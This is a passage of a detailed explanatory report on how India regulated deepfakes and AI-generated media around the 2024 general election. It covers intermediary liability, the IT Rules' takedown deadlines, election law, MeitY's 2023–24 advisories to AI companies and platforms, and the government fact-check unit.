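# India's regulation of AI-generated media in the 2024 general election and since

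## Platform law, election law and messaging in India before the campaign

India elected the 18th Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, in a general election that ran from 19 April to 1 June 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sought a third term. By then, software that copies a person's face or voice had become cheap and easy to use, and people on several sides of Indian politics were using it to make synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered. Officials worried most about deepfakes, which are realistic clips of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Cheapfakes, an older form of deception, need no AI because they use genuine footage that someone has cut, mislabeled or reused.

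India had no statute on deepfakes when the campaign began. Officials relied on laws written for other purposes, chiefly the Information Technology Act of 2000, the rules under it (the IT Rules) and the Representation of the People Act of 1951. From late 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) also issued advisories, which are letters telling companies how to comply, not rules. In February 2026 it amended the IT Rules. According to *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, platforms must now label realistic AI-made content and remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36 hours.

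### The electorate and its phones

The Election Commission of India announced the election schedule on 16 March 2024 in a press note, *General Elections* (2024). It counted 968.8 million registered voters, up from 896 million in 2019, including more than 18.4 million aged 18 or 19. They would vote for 543 seats at 1,048,202 polling stations, and four states would hold assembly elections at the same time. About 646 million people voted, according to the Commission's *Atlas 2024* (2025).

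An election of that size needs more than 12 million officials, as well as security forces that move from state to state, so the Commission holds it in phases. In 2024 there were seven, with voting on 19 and 26 April, 7, 13, 20 and 25 May and 1 June, and counting on 4 June, according to PTC News' *Lok Sabha Election 2024* (2024). Each phase was the size of a large country's national election. The first covered 102 seats, with 166.3 million voters and 1.8 million staff, according to the Commission's *India set to celebrate world's biggest festival of democracy* (2024). The last covered 57 seats and 100.6 million electors, according to its *7th and last phase of Lok Sabha election 2024 tomorrow* (2024).

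The voting schedule matters for any rule with a deadline, because polling days were five to eleven days apart. A complaint procedure that takes two weeks is longer than any of those gaps. A false clip from the first week could still reach people six weeks later, before they had voted.

Language divides this audience further. The Eighth Schedule of the Constitution lists 22 languages, and many voters in the south and north-east do not follow a speech in Hindi. Parties therefore have a legitimate reason to want voice-cloning and translation tools, while fact-checkers and content moderators have to repeat their work in many languages.

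More than half of Indians were active internet users in early 2024, and forecasts put the number at 900 million by 2025, according to Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024). The article also reports that WhatsApp had 400 million users in India "at last count", the most in any country. That figure is second-hand and undated, and the true number in 2024 was probably higher. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipients can read them. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, told the Reuters Institute that such apps make it hard to find context for what people are watching. Unlike a post on X or YouTube, a video in a family group has no public address that a fact-checker can visit or an official can cite.

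### What the tools do

Most political deepfakes are made with three kinds of software. One kind, the face-swap program, learns the features of a person's face from photographs or video and draws them onto another person's head in existing footage, keeping the second person's pose and expression. Early versions needed hundreds of images and hours of computing for each target, but later ones can work from a single clear photograph.

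Lip-sync software changes much less of the picture. It redraws the mouth in genuine footage, frame by frame, to match a new soundtrack. The podium, gestures and crowd are real, which is a large part of why the result convinces people.

The new soundtrack often comes from a voice-cloning tool. Its developers have already trained it on many people's speech, so it needs only a short sample of a new speaker, sometimes less than a minute, to copy their pitch, accent and timbre. It can then read any typed text in that voice or convert someone else's recording into it. Politicians are easy targets because hours of clean recordings of their speech are online. Audio without video is also the cheapest to fake and gives the fewest clues, since there are no blurred teeth or odd blinking to notice.

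Tools for detecting AI-generated media are weaker than the tools for making it. Gregory argued in the Reuters Institute article that detectors offer a signal at best, because each tends to recognise a particular method of manipulation and methods change quickly. A politician can therefore dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In 2023 K. Annamalai of the BJP released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in the state of Tamil Nadu from the rival DMK, appeared to accuse his own colleagues of corruption. Thiagarajan said that AI had produced them. The news site Rest of World asked independent experts to examine the clips, and they concluded that someone might have tampered with the first and that the second was authentic.

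### Safe harbour: section 79 and the *Shreya Singhal* judgment

Anyone who makes a false clip is liable under ordinary criminal and civil law, if the police can find them. Whether the company whose service carries the clip is also liable is a harder legal question. Parliament wrote the Information Technology Act before social networks existed, and the Act does not mention them. Digital Planet's *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) explains that Indian law treats social networks as intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit other people's content. The lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, also lists telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes as intermediaries.

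Intermediaries have a protection called safe harbour, which Parliament added in 2008, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The provision, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), works in three steps.

1. Sub-section (1) grants the protection: an intermediary is not liable for third-party content that it hosts or makes available, whatever any other law provides.
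2. Sub-section (2) attaches conditions. Either the service merely gives access to a system over which others send content, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or choose or alter what it contains. In both cases the intermediary must also observe "due diligence" and follow the government's guidelines.
3. Sub-section (3) takes the protection away from an intermediary that took part in the unlawful act. It also takes it away from one that fails to remove material "expeditiously" after gaining "actual knowledge", or after a government agency notifies it, that someone is using the material to break the law.

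When a company loses safe harbour, a prosecutor or claimant must still prove that it committed an offence or civil wrong. But the company then has to defend itself post by post, and it may carry hundreds of millions of posts in India. For most firms, that prospect is enough to make them comply.

The text left unclear what counted as "actual knowledge". If an email from a politician was enough, a cautious platform would delete whatever anyone complained about. The Supreme Court addressed this in 2015 in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a case better known for striking down section 66A, which had made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime. The Court held that an intermediary has actual knowledge only when it receives an order. According to the case summary in Stanford's World Intermediary Liability Map, a platform is therefore liable for ignoring an order to remove illegal content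 but not for ignoring a private request. The judges reasoned that companies receiving millions of requests could not fairly decide which were legitimate. They also limited such orders to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows restrictions on speech, including public order, defamation and incitement to an offence.

The judgment protected users from private pressure more than from official pressure. Either a court order or a notification from a government agency can start the time limit for removing content, so an official does not need to go to a judge. The Court also left in place section 69A, which separately allows the central government to order content to be blocked on grounds such as national security and public order.

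### The IT Rules in late 2023

The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) detail the "due diligence" required by section 79 and replaced a shorter set from 2011. An intermediary that neglects the 2021 rules fails to meet a condition of safe harbour.

Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content that users may not post or share. It does not mention AI, but several entries fit a deepfake: content that impersonates another person; misleads people about a message's origin, or knowingly and intentionally communicates something patently false; is obscene or invades bodily privacy; promotes enmity between religious groups or castes with intent to incite violence; or breaks any other law. An April 2023 amendment extended the list to statements about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit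 had identified as false.

The intermediary's duty regarding this list changed in October 2022. Until then it only had to tell users, in its terms of service, not to post such things. Since the amendment it must make "reasonable efforts" to cause them not to. The same amendment removed the words "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list, so a complaint about an insulting clip has to rest on another entry, such as impersonation or falsehood. Prateek Waghre, who headed the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, objected in the Reuters Institute article that nobody had explained what efforts would count as reasonable, although people had raised the point during consultation. He also found the falsehood clause muddled, because it prohibits "misinformation" that someone spreads intentionally, when the word usually implies the absence of intent. Both objections seem right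 on the text, which left platforms in late 2023 unable to know how much effort was enough.

The deadlines were much clearer. MeitY had set four, and the one that applied depended on who was complaining and about what.

- After a court order or a notification from an authorised government agency, the intermediary had to remove the content as early as possible and within 36 hours at most.
- After a complaint from the person shown, or from someone on that person's behalf, about nudity, sexual content or "impersonation in an electronic form, including artificially morphed images", it had 24 hours to take all reasonable and practicable measures to remove the content. The wording names images only as an example, so it covers a cloned voice too.
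- After a complaint from anyone about most other entries in the prohibited list, including falsehood and impersonation, it had 72 hours. The October 2022 amendment introduced this limit.
- For any remaining grievance it had 15 days. It had to acknowledge every complaint within 24 hours.

The 24-hour and 72-hour limits are in tension with *Shreya Singhal*, because they require platforms to act on private requests by a deadline, while the Court had held that a private request does not give a platform actual knowledge. The two are compatible only because they concern different parts of section 79. Ignoring an order falls under sub-section (3), while ignoring a complaint is a lapse in due diligence under sub-section (2). The legal risk to a company is much the same either way. The Rules do remove the opposite worry, that a platform could lose protection by moderating because it would be "selecting"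 content. They provide that removing prohibited material, voluntarily or after a complaint, does not breach the conditions for protection.

The government also introduced Grievance Appellate Committees in October 2022. A user who disagrees with a platform's decision, or gets no decision in time, may appeal within 30 days to a panel of two independent members and one serving official, all appointed by the central government. Appeals are handled online, and the panel must try to decide within 30 days. The platform must comply and publish a report that it has done so. Users can seek a remedy without a lawyer, and government appointees can overrule a company on what stays up. The process is slow for an election, since 72 hours for the platform's decision and 30 days for the appeal could take up most of the time between the first and last polling days.

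Social networks with at least five million registered users in India, including WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube and X, are "significant social media intermediaries" and have extra duties. Each must employ three people in India: a chief compliance officer who is personally liable in proceedings if the company neglects due diligence, a contact available to the police at all hours, and a grievance officer. Each must also publish monthly figures on complaints and removals. These platforms must "endeavour" to use automated tools to find content "exactly identical" to something they have already removed under an official order, which excludes copies that have been cropped or trimmed by even a second. When a platform removes prohibited content on its own initiative, it must first notify the user who posted it, give reasons and allow a challenge. This safeguard is fair but can slow removal.

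### The Election Commission, the Model Code and the election offences

MeitY regulates platforms, but elections fall under the Election Commission, which Article 324 of the Constitution puts in charge of national and state polls. The Supreme Court has held since 1978 that the Commission may act on its own authority on matters that election statutes don't cover. Its main instrument is the Model Code of Conduct, which sets standards for parties, candidates and governments from the moment the Commission announces the election schedule, as it did on 16 March 2024. Under the Code, parties should criticise rivals on their policies and past record, not their private lives, and should avoid unverified allegations and appeals to caste or communal feeling.

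The Election Commission of India's *Model Code of Conduct* (2024), a set of training slides from its Delhi office, describes the Code as "not enforceable by law" but warns that breaches attract "specific penal action". The penalties come from statutes, under which many breaches of the Code are also crimes or "corrupt practices". The Commission itself can transfer officials, issue notices and directions, and suspend or withdraw a party's official recognition under a 1968 order on election symbols. It has good reason to hesitate over suspending or withdrawing recognition mid-campaign, because this would lead to long litigation in which the Code's lack of legal force would count against the Commission, as the news site Newslaundry (2024) pointed out nine days after the election schedule came out.

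In its March press note, the Commission reminded parties that the Code covers what they and their candidates post on social media. Candidates had to declare their genuine accounts and count online campaigning, including the salaries of people who run the accounts, as election spending. Political advertisements on television, radio, websites and social media, and in bulk texts and recorded voice messages, needed advance approval from a certification committee. The large platforms also agreed to follow a voluntary code of ethics from 2019. Advance approval is a strong check on paid advertising, but it does not cover clips uploaded by unpaid supporters.

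Section 126 of the 1951 Act bans the display of election matter on television or similar apparatus in an area during the 48 hours before polls close there. A breach carries up to two years in prison. Because voting took place in seven phases, one district could be in its silent period while leaders campaigned in the next, and their speeches reached voters in the silent district by phone.

The election offences that come closest to covering deepfakes are narrow. Section 123(4) of the 1951 Act makes it a corrupt practice for a candidate, or someone acting with the candidate's consent, to publish a statement of fact about a rival's personal character or conduct that the publisher does not believe to be true. The remedy is a petition to a High Court after the result, and the winner can lose the seat. Section 171G of the Indian Penal Code, in force until July 2024, applied to anyone who published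 such a statement to affect an election, but the only penalty was a fine. The election offence of impersonation covers voting in someone else's name, not copying a candidate's voice.

Police could turn to general criminal law for heavier penalties. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act carries up to three years in prison for cheating by impersonation through a computer. Cheating in Indian law means deceiving people into doing something that harms them, so the section suits voice-cloning fraud better than a faked speech. Section 469 of the Penal Code, which covered forgery intended to harm a reputation, was a closer fit for faked speeches and also carried up to three years. Both offences required prosecutors to identify a culprit and prove that person's state of mind.

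### One false clip, hour by hour

Suppose a constituency votes on Monday 13 May 2024, in the fourth phase. At 9 a.m. on the Friday before, someone anonymously posts a video on a large public platform in which a local candidate seems to promise to abolish a popular welfare scheme. The footage is real, but the voice is cloned and the lips have been altered to match. The rules at the time gave the platform these deadlines.

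| Friday 10 May | Event | Rule | Platform must act by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The clip goes up | 3(1)(b) | No deadline, only "reasonable efforts" |
| 11 a.m. | The candidate complains of impersonation | 3(2)(b) | Saturday, 11 a.m. |
| Noon | A voter complains that the clip is false | 3(2)(a) | Monday, noon, with polling under way |
| 3 p.m. | An authorised agency notifies the platform, or a court order arrives | 3(1)(d) | Sunday, 3 a.m. |

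The platform must act soonest on the candidate's own complaint, but the candidate has to hear about the clip first. An official notice gives the platform longer, but only that notice obliges it to look for identical copies. If the police ask in writing for the uploader's details, the platform has 72 hours to hand over what it holds, and it must keep the deleted clip for 180 days as evidence. The Election Commission can send a notice to a rival party if evidence links the account to that party. A false promise about policy probably falls outside section 171G, since it does not concern the candidate's personal character or conduct.

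At 10 a.m. on Friday, an hour after the upload, a viewer saves the video and forwards it to several WhatsApp groups. The platform can meet every deadline in the table without affecting those copies. The prohibited list still applies on WhatsApp, and the 24-hour rule extends to content that a service has "transmitted". But the 24-hour rule requires only "practicable" measures, and because WhatsApp cannot read messages, it can act on little beyond what recipients report, for instance by banning an account.

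The 36-hour rule fits messaging less well. It covers information that an intermediary hosts, stores or publishes, and rule 3(1)(e) exempts the automatic, temporary storage involved in passing a message on. An order to trace the first sender is available only for grave offences carrying at least five years in prison, and the likely charges here carry much shorter sentences. The person who forwarded the clip may have committed an offence if they knew it was false, but most people who forward such clips do not know. By Saturday morning, when the public post is due to come down, the video is saved on the phones of people who will vote on Monday, and no deadline in the IT Rules applies to those copies.

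## November 2023 to March 2024: the advisories to AI companies and platforms

A non-political video prompted the government's response. On 9 October 2023 Zara Patel, a British-Indian woman with more than 400,000 Instagram followers, posted a video of herself in a lift. Someone replaced her face with that of Rashmika Mandanna, a well-known film actress, and by 13 October a fan account had posted the altered video on Instagram. The fact-checking site Alt News found more than 8.2 million views on that post and another 4.6 million on a Facebook fan page. Patel's own face is visible for a split second at the start of the altered video.

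A fact-check on X exposed the clip on 5 November, 23 days after the fan account posted it. The 24-hour limit for removing impersonations did not help during those weeks, because it starts only when the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains. On 6 November Mandanna wrote on X that the video was "extremely scary" and called for urgent action. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, responded the same day that platforms already had a legal duty to remove misinformation. MeitY issued its first advisory on 7 November.

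The police took longer. They had opened a case by 10 November, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Investigates Viral Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Video Incident* (2023), an entry in its AI incident log. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*, a legal news report from late December, mentions four arrests. OECD's *Rashmika Mandanna speaks out against viral deepfake video* (2024), a log entry dated 31 January 2024, records the arrest of the clip's creator, which therefore came at most 87 days after the exposure.

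On 17 November, at a Diwali gathering at his party's headquarters, Prime Minister Modi called deepfakes a grave danger to society and said he had asked the makers of ChatGPT to flag the risk, Tandon reported in The Tribune. His example was a video that seemed to show him dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance, which he said he had not done since his schooldays. The dancer was a lookalike, Vikas Mahante. Hazel Gandhi (2023) had identified him eight days earlier in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, for the fact-checking site BOOM, and Mahante confirmed that the video showed him at a Diwali event in Britain. The video was therefore a cheapfake, real footage presented misleadingly, rather than a deepfake, and no rule about AI would have covered it.

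Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, met technology companies, academics and the industry body Nasscom on 23 November. He told reporters afterwards that draft rules might be ready within ten days and that the government was considering penalties for both creators and platforms, according to Shinde's *India to have draft regulation on deepfakes in 10 days*. According to the ministry's own, more cautious statement, carried in Governance Now's *Deepfake* (2023), the participants would have ten days to identify "actionable items" on detection, prevention, reporting and public awareness, and MeitY would meanwhile start drafting and invite public comments.

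The ten days ended on 3 December. On 26 December, MeitY issued another advisory instead of draft rules. JURIST reported that there was still no draft, and the government now said it would amend the IT Rules "if and when required". Binding rules on AI-generated content did not arrive until February 2026.

### The November and December advisories

MeitY's November advisory reminded significant social media intermediaries of deadlines they already had, but accounts differ on how long it gave them. A PTI story carried by LatestLY and a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes*, both put the limit at 36 hours from a report. *Govt. Orders Removal of Deepfakes Within 24 Hours of Complaint* (2023), in the film trade paper Film Information, put it at 24. The IT Rules contain both limits, 36 hours for official orders and 24 for complaints by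 the person impersonated. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that platforms had 36 hours from a report by any user or by the government, although the limit for an ordinary user's complaint of falsehood was actually 72 hours.

A month later, MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), an answer to a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, described what the ministry had told platforms. They were to write the prohibited list into their user agreements, make users aware of it, remove offending content within the existing time limits and expect to lose safe harbour if they failed. These instructions closely followed the Rules. The one addition was a suggestion that platforms "may" adopt technology to identify content that broke the Rules.

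The December advisory went further and covered all intermediaries. A government press release, reprinted in CRN's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, described it as the result of a month of talks between Chandrasekhar and the platforms. MeitY did not release the full text at the time, but its parliamentary answer of 9 February 2024, *Issue of Deepfakes in India*, listed nine directions. Several repeated the Rules, requiring platforms to keep users from posting prohibited content, remove impersonations "including those created using deepfakes", obey the Grievance Appellate Committees and offer a simple way to report violations. One direction, on advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, did not concern synthetic media.

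Other directions were new. The IT Rules require a platform to remind users of its terms at least once a year. According to *MeitY's Advisory to Curb Deepfakes in India*, a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, MeitY now wanted platforms to show users the list of prohibited content when they registered, at every login and whenever they uploaded or shared something. Read literally, this would require a messaging app to show a legal warning each time a user forwarded a video. Platforms also had to state in their terms that they were obliged to report legal violations to the police. The Rules contain a narrower duty, to help the police within 72 hours of a request.

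### Gemini's answer about the Prime Minister

A text response from Google's Gemini chatbot led to the next advisory. In February 2024, a post on X showed Gemini's answer to a user who asked whether Modi was a fascist. According to the Reuters Institute article, the answer described him as "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and cited the BJP's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reportedly produced no clear answer.

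On 23 February Chandrasekhar wrote on X that this directly violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Google responded that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that platforms were not exempt from the law.

His legal claim was weak. Rule 3(1)(b) lists what users may not post, but this text came from Google's own model. The answer also reported an accusation and attributed it to "some experts", which is hard to fit under "patently false". The comparison with Trump and Xi supports a fairer complaint, that the model treated leaders unevenly, but the Rules did not cover that. Seven days later MeitY sent companies a letter that addressed uneven treatment.

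### The letter of 1 March

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is barely two pages long. An official in the ministry's cyber law group signed it and attached the December advisory, which it continues. It opens with a complaint that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their due diligence, but gives no examples.

1. Companies must ensure that AI models, software or algorithms on their systems do not permit users to post or share anything on the rule 3(1)(b) list, or to break the IT Act in other ways. The Rules require "reasonable efforts" here, and this clause has no such limit.
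2. Their systems must not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of the electoral process.
3. Companies may offer "under-testing / unreliable" models, software or algorithms on the "Indian Internet" only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". They must also label the output as possibly wrong, and may use a "consent popup" to warn users.
4. Their terms of service must explain that people who deal in unlawful information may lose their posts or accounts and face punishment.
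5. If a service lets people create or alter text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, the company should label that material or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier". The mark should show that the company's system made the item, or identify the user, the company and the "creator or first originator".
6. Companies that break the Act or the Rules, and their users "when identified", may face prosecution.
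7. Companies must comply at once and send MeitY an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, which meant by 16 March.

The metadata clause was much broader than the ministry's own description of a deepfake. Three weeks earlier, MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to the lower house, had described deepfakes as AI-made audio or video meant "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive". The letter's clause also covered text and did not require intent to deceive. It applied to any item that "may be used potentially" to mislead, which includes satire, a dubbed speech and an authorised likeness of a party's own leader.

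The permission clause drew most of the anger. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and Pratik Desai, founder of the farming assistant Kissan AI, found it demotivating, according to the start-up news site Inc42. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), a brief for the National University of Singapore, described start-ups' fear that the requirement could put young firms out of business before they had a working product and would favour large companies that can handle heavy compliance work. The worry about large companies is sound, because an application costs about the same to prepare whatever the applicant's size.

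### The retreat of 4 and 15 March

By 4 March, three days after the letter, both ministers had narrowed it. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it was for "significant and large platforms" and not for start-ups. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (AZB & Partners, 2024) points out that neither the Act nor the Rules defines those terms. Chandrasekhar also advised anyone who put error-prone AI on the public internet to use labels and obtain consent, and told major platforms to "take permission from govt" first. Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said the letter applied only to significant social media intermediaries and was not binding. A large company could reasonably have concluded from these statements either that it needed permission or that it did not.

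MeitY replaced the letter on the evening of Friday 15 March, 14 days after issuing it. According to the PTI report in Udayavani, the new text was "in suppression of" the old one, presumably a slip for "supersession". The Election Commission announced the election schedule the next day.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only | Permission dropped |
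| Status report | Due within 15 days | None | Dropped |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Also any other law in force | Widened |
| Bias and electoral integrity | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Same | Kept |
| Pop-up warning | "Consent popup" suggested | Pop-up or an equivalent | Loosened |
| Terms of service | Must explain the consequences of unlawful content | Same | Kept |
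| Label or metadata | Shows that the company's system made the item, or identifies the user and first originator | Shows that the company's system made the item; if a user changes it, identifies that user or their computer | Changed |
| Prosecution warning | Companies and users | Same | Kept |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate | Kept |
| Recipients | Addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, sent to eight | Same | Kept |

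The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) treats the new metadata wording as an extension because it covers anyone who edits an item, not only its first maker. AZB & Partners observed that MeitY left out both ministers' clarifications, so the text still covered every intermediary and every "platform", a word the law does not define. The relaxed clause on under-tested AI now also covered "further development" on existing models, in the wording Inc42 quoted, which would include a small firm adapting someone else's model. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) summed up the change as the same obligations in milder language. That is fair except that the revision dropped the permission clause, the only one that could have stopped a product from launching.

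MeitY sent the letter to far fewer companies than it was addressed to. According to Business Today, the recipients were Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI) and the Indian network ShareChat, and the same eight had received the December and 1 March advisories. The ministry therefore contacted OpenAI through Microsoft, its largest investor. Inc42 reported that Adobe and the Indian model developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive the letter. No specialist maker of face-swap, lip-sync or voice-cloning software was on the list, although political deepfakes mostly come from such tools. The recipients could limit how a clip spread, but most had little control over how people made it.

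### "Under-testing" and the problem of a pass mark

To enforce the permission clause, an official would have had to decide whether a given model was under test or unreliable. Tripathy notes that there was no testing standard, certification, recognised laboratory or "sandbox" where a company could try a product under supervision. The letter also left out what a company should submit and how it should apply. Tripathy adds that the most widely used AI tools change constantly and still make errors.

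Language models make the difficulty worse because they usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Reliability is therefore a rate, such as the share of wrong answers on a set of questions, and it depends on the questions. A model may be good at arithmetic but bad at biography, or good in English but bad in Odia. Calling a model "unreliable" requires choosing the questions and the highest acceptable error rate, and MeitY chose neither. Companies also update their models often, and MeitY did not specify in the letter whether each update needed fresh permission.

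The replacement advisory kept the same undefined words, so the scope of its labelling duty was also unclear, though with smaller consequences. The media law site IPRMENTLAW reasoned that no company can guarantee the accuracy of its AI, so the duty would cover every AI product. Companies could at least comply by labelling everything. ChatGPT already had a line below its text box about possible mistakes, but the site could not tell whether this counted as an "equivalent mechanism". JSA also found it odd that MeitY wanted to deliver a warning through a consent pop-up, which is meant to obtain agreement.

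The clause on bias and elections was even vaguer, and it remained unchanged. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a chatbot that gave accurate information about a political leader could be said to threaten the electoral process, which was a realistic concern after the Gemini affair. Tripathy gives a technical reason why no developer could promise that a model is free of bias. Many Indian languages attach gender to nouns, so a model can produce gendered output where a user expects a neutral answer, and tests designed for English will not detect this.

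### Why the metadata would not last

MeitY's metadata clause had a sensible aim. If each AI-made file carried a serial number, an investigator could read the number on a deepfake, ask the company whose account it belonged to, and find the maker. IPRMENTLAW thought this useful for punishing people who make criminal deepfakes, and it would work against careless makers.

Metadata, however, is text stored in the file beside the picture or sound. Suppose a face-swap service writes an identifier into a video's metadata. The maker trims the video in an editing program, and many such programs export a new file without the old metadata. The maker uploads that file to a social network, which compresses it again. A viewer records the phone's screen, which creates a new video containing only what the screen showed, and sends it through WhatsApp, which compresses it once more. The identifier could disappear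 at any of these steps without anyone trying to remove it.

A watermark hidden in the pixels or the sound lasts better because it is part of the content itself. It can survive moderate compression, but cropping, filters or deliberate interference can weaken it, and only someone with the matching detector can read it. AZB & Partners noted that people can easily remove such marks at the point of origin and that the methods were less developed for audio and video than for other media. A visible label is simpler, but people can remove it by cropping.

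Both methods also depend on the software that makes the file. Someone who runs a free voice-cloning program on a home computer can switch the marking off, leaving nothing for a platform to detect when it later receives the clip. AZB & Partners pointed out that a platform has little means of labelling a file it did not generate. Identifying the "first originator" was harder still on encrypted services. Tripathy recalls that tracing the origin of messages had already caused technical difficulty for WhatsApp.

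At the meeting on 23 November, Vaishnaw called watermarks and labels basic requirements but said many wrongdoers had found ways around them, Shinde reported. On 1 March 2024 his ministry told companies to make the identifier "permanent" but did not name a method.

### Did the advisories bind anyone?

MeitY did not identify a section of the IT Act that let it license software. Tripathy notes that the letters often refer to rule 3, which the government made under section 87 of the Act, but she found no provision there for licensing AI and thought the permission clause was arguably an overreach. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Indian courts have repeatedly held that advisories are not binding, and MeitY may not have had the power to issue one on AI governance at all.

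The closest legal basis for the advisories is section 79(2), under which an intermediary keeps safe harbour only if it follows guidelines that the central government "may prescribe". The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. Rules must appear in the official gazette and go before Parliament, and a letter from an official meets neither requirement. MeitY could have amended the existing rules instead. According to AZB & Partners, it indicated in January that it might amend rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if a planned Digital India Act took too long. It did not make that amendment before the election.

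In the ministry's defence, the advisories mostly explained existing duties. The Rules already prohibited impersonation and falsehood, and required platforms to warn their users. Tripathy reads the March replacement as a cautionary note on how rule 3 applies to AI, and concludes that the letter itself may not be binding, but a company that ignores it may also be breaching the Rules, which are binding. This defence covers the clauses on unlawful content and terms of service, but not those on permission, bias, permanent metadata or status reports, because rule 3 contains no such requirements.

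The other view is that the letters put pressure on companies whatever their legal status. MeitY lent support to this view in its parliamentary answer of 7 February, *Action Against Deepfakes*, when it warned that a company that neglected the duties in the December advisory would end up "automatically losing" safe harbour. That was an overstatement, because a platform loses safe harbour for breaching the Rules, and in practice a court decides whether it has breached them when someone brings a case. The law firm Saraf and Partners concluded that the March text was probably not enforceable in itself, but that officials seemed, from its language and their own comments, to expect everyone to comply.

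Platforms had reasons to take such expectations seriously. According to the Reuters Institute article, X suspended accounts covering a farmers' protest in early 2024 because of government orders that carried possible imprisonment, and said publicly that it disagreed with them. The advisories were not formal orders, but the large platforms deal with the same government on both, and their compliance officers in India face personal liability for lapses.

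The two readings are more compatible than their supporters admit. Clauses that restated the Rules added nothing, because the Rules already bound the companies, and there was no legal penalty for ignoring clauses that went beyond them. But a company could find out which clauses were which only by refusing to comply and waiting for a prosecution, and few would take that risk over a warning label. IPRMENTLAW reported that MeitY officials described the replacement advisory as guidance, not regulation, yet the text still contained a threat of criminal prosecution. In 2026 the ministry proposed making its advisories binding, which suggests that they were not binding already.

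Nachiappan takes a more favourable view of the episode. He sees the reversal as agile, because the government tried something, heard the objections and settled on self-regulation within two weeks. The government did move quickly, and amending a statute would have taken years. But any start-up founder could have raised the same objections in a short consultation beforehand, and MeitY could issue and revise the advisory so quickly only because a letter requires no consultation. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, also welcomed the revision as a balance between user safety and innovation, but listed the terms that the ministry had not defined.

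### Evidence of compliance

There is very little evidence of whether platforms complied with the advisories. In December a member of the Rajya Sabha asked whether the government audited the time platforms took to remove objectionable content. The ministry's reply, *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes*, does not answer that part of the question. In February, in *Issue of Deepfakes in India*, MeitY assured the same house that it was "regularly monitoring" compliance with the Rules and the December advisory, but again gave no figures. The status reports would have supplied some evidence, at least from the companies themselves, but MeitY withdrew the requirement the evening before they were due.

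A few weeks after the row over Modi, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution", according to the Reuters Institute article. Google had announced similar limits for elections elsewhere in December 2023, though, so the advisory was at most part of the reason. OpenAI representatives met the Election Commission in February to discuss how to prevent misuse of ChatGPT, Tripathy notes, before MeitY sent the March letter. Voting began on 19 April, 35 days after the replacement advisory.

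## The government fact-check unit and the courts

The advisories had doubtful legal force, but MeitY also had a binding rule on false content. On 6 April 2023, a year before the election, it amended rule 3(1)(b)(v) of the IT Rules, which lists deceptive and false content as prohibited. The amendment added information about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". The new clause could not be applied until MeitY named the unit in the official gazette. MeitY did so on 20 March 2024, four days after the Election Commission announced the election schedule, and the Supreme Court suspended the unit's powers the next day.

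### How the clause was meant to work

The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's publicity office, already ran a fact-checking unit that posted corrections on social media, but platforms were free to ignore them. The amendment gave an official unit's findings legal consequences in three steps.

1. The unit identifies an item about central government business as fake, false or misleading.
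2. The item now falls within the prohibited list, so intermediaries must make reasonable efforts not to host it and to stop users from sharing it.
3. Under rule 7, an intermediary that fails to do so loses safe harbour and becomes open to punishment under any applicable law.

The clause did not define "business", "fake", "false" or "misleading". It also did not require the unit to notify the person who posted the item, hear their side or give reasons.

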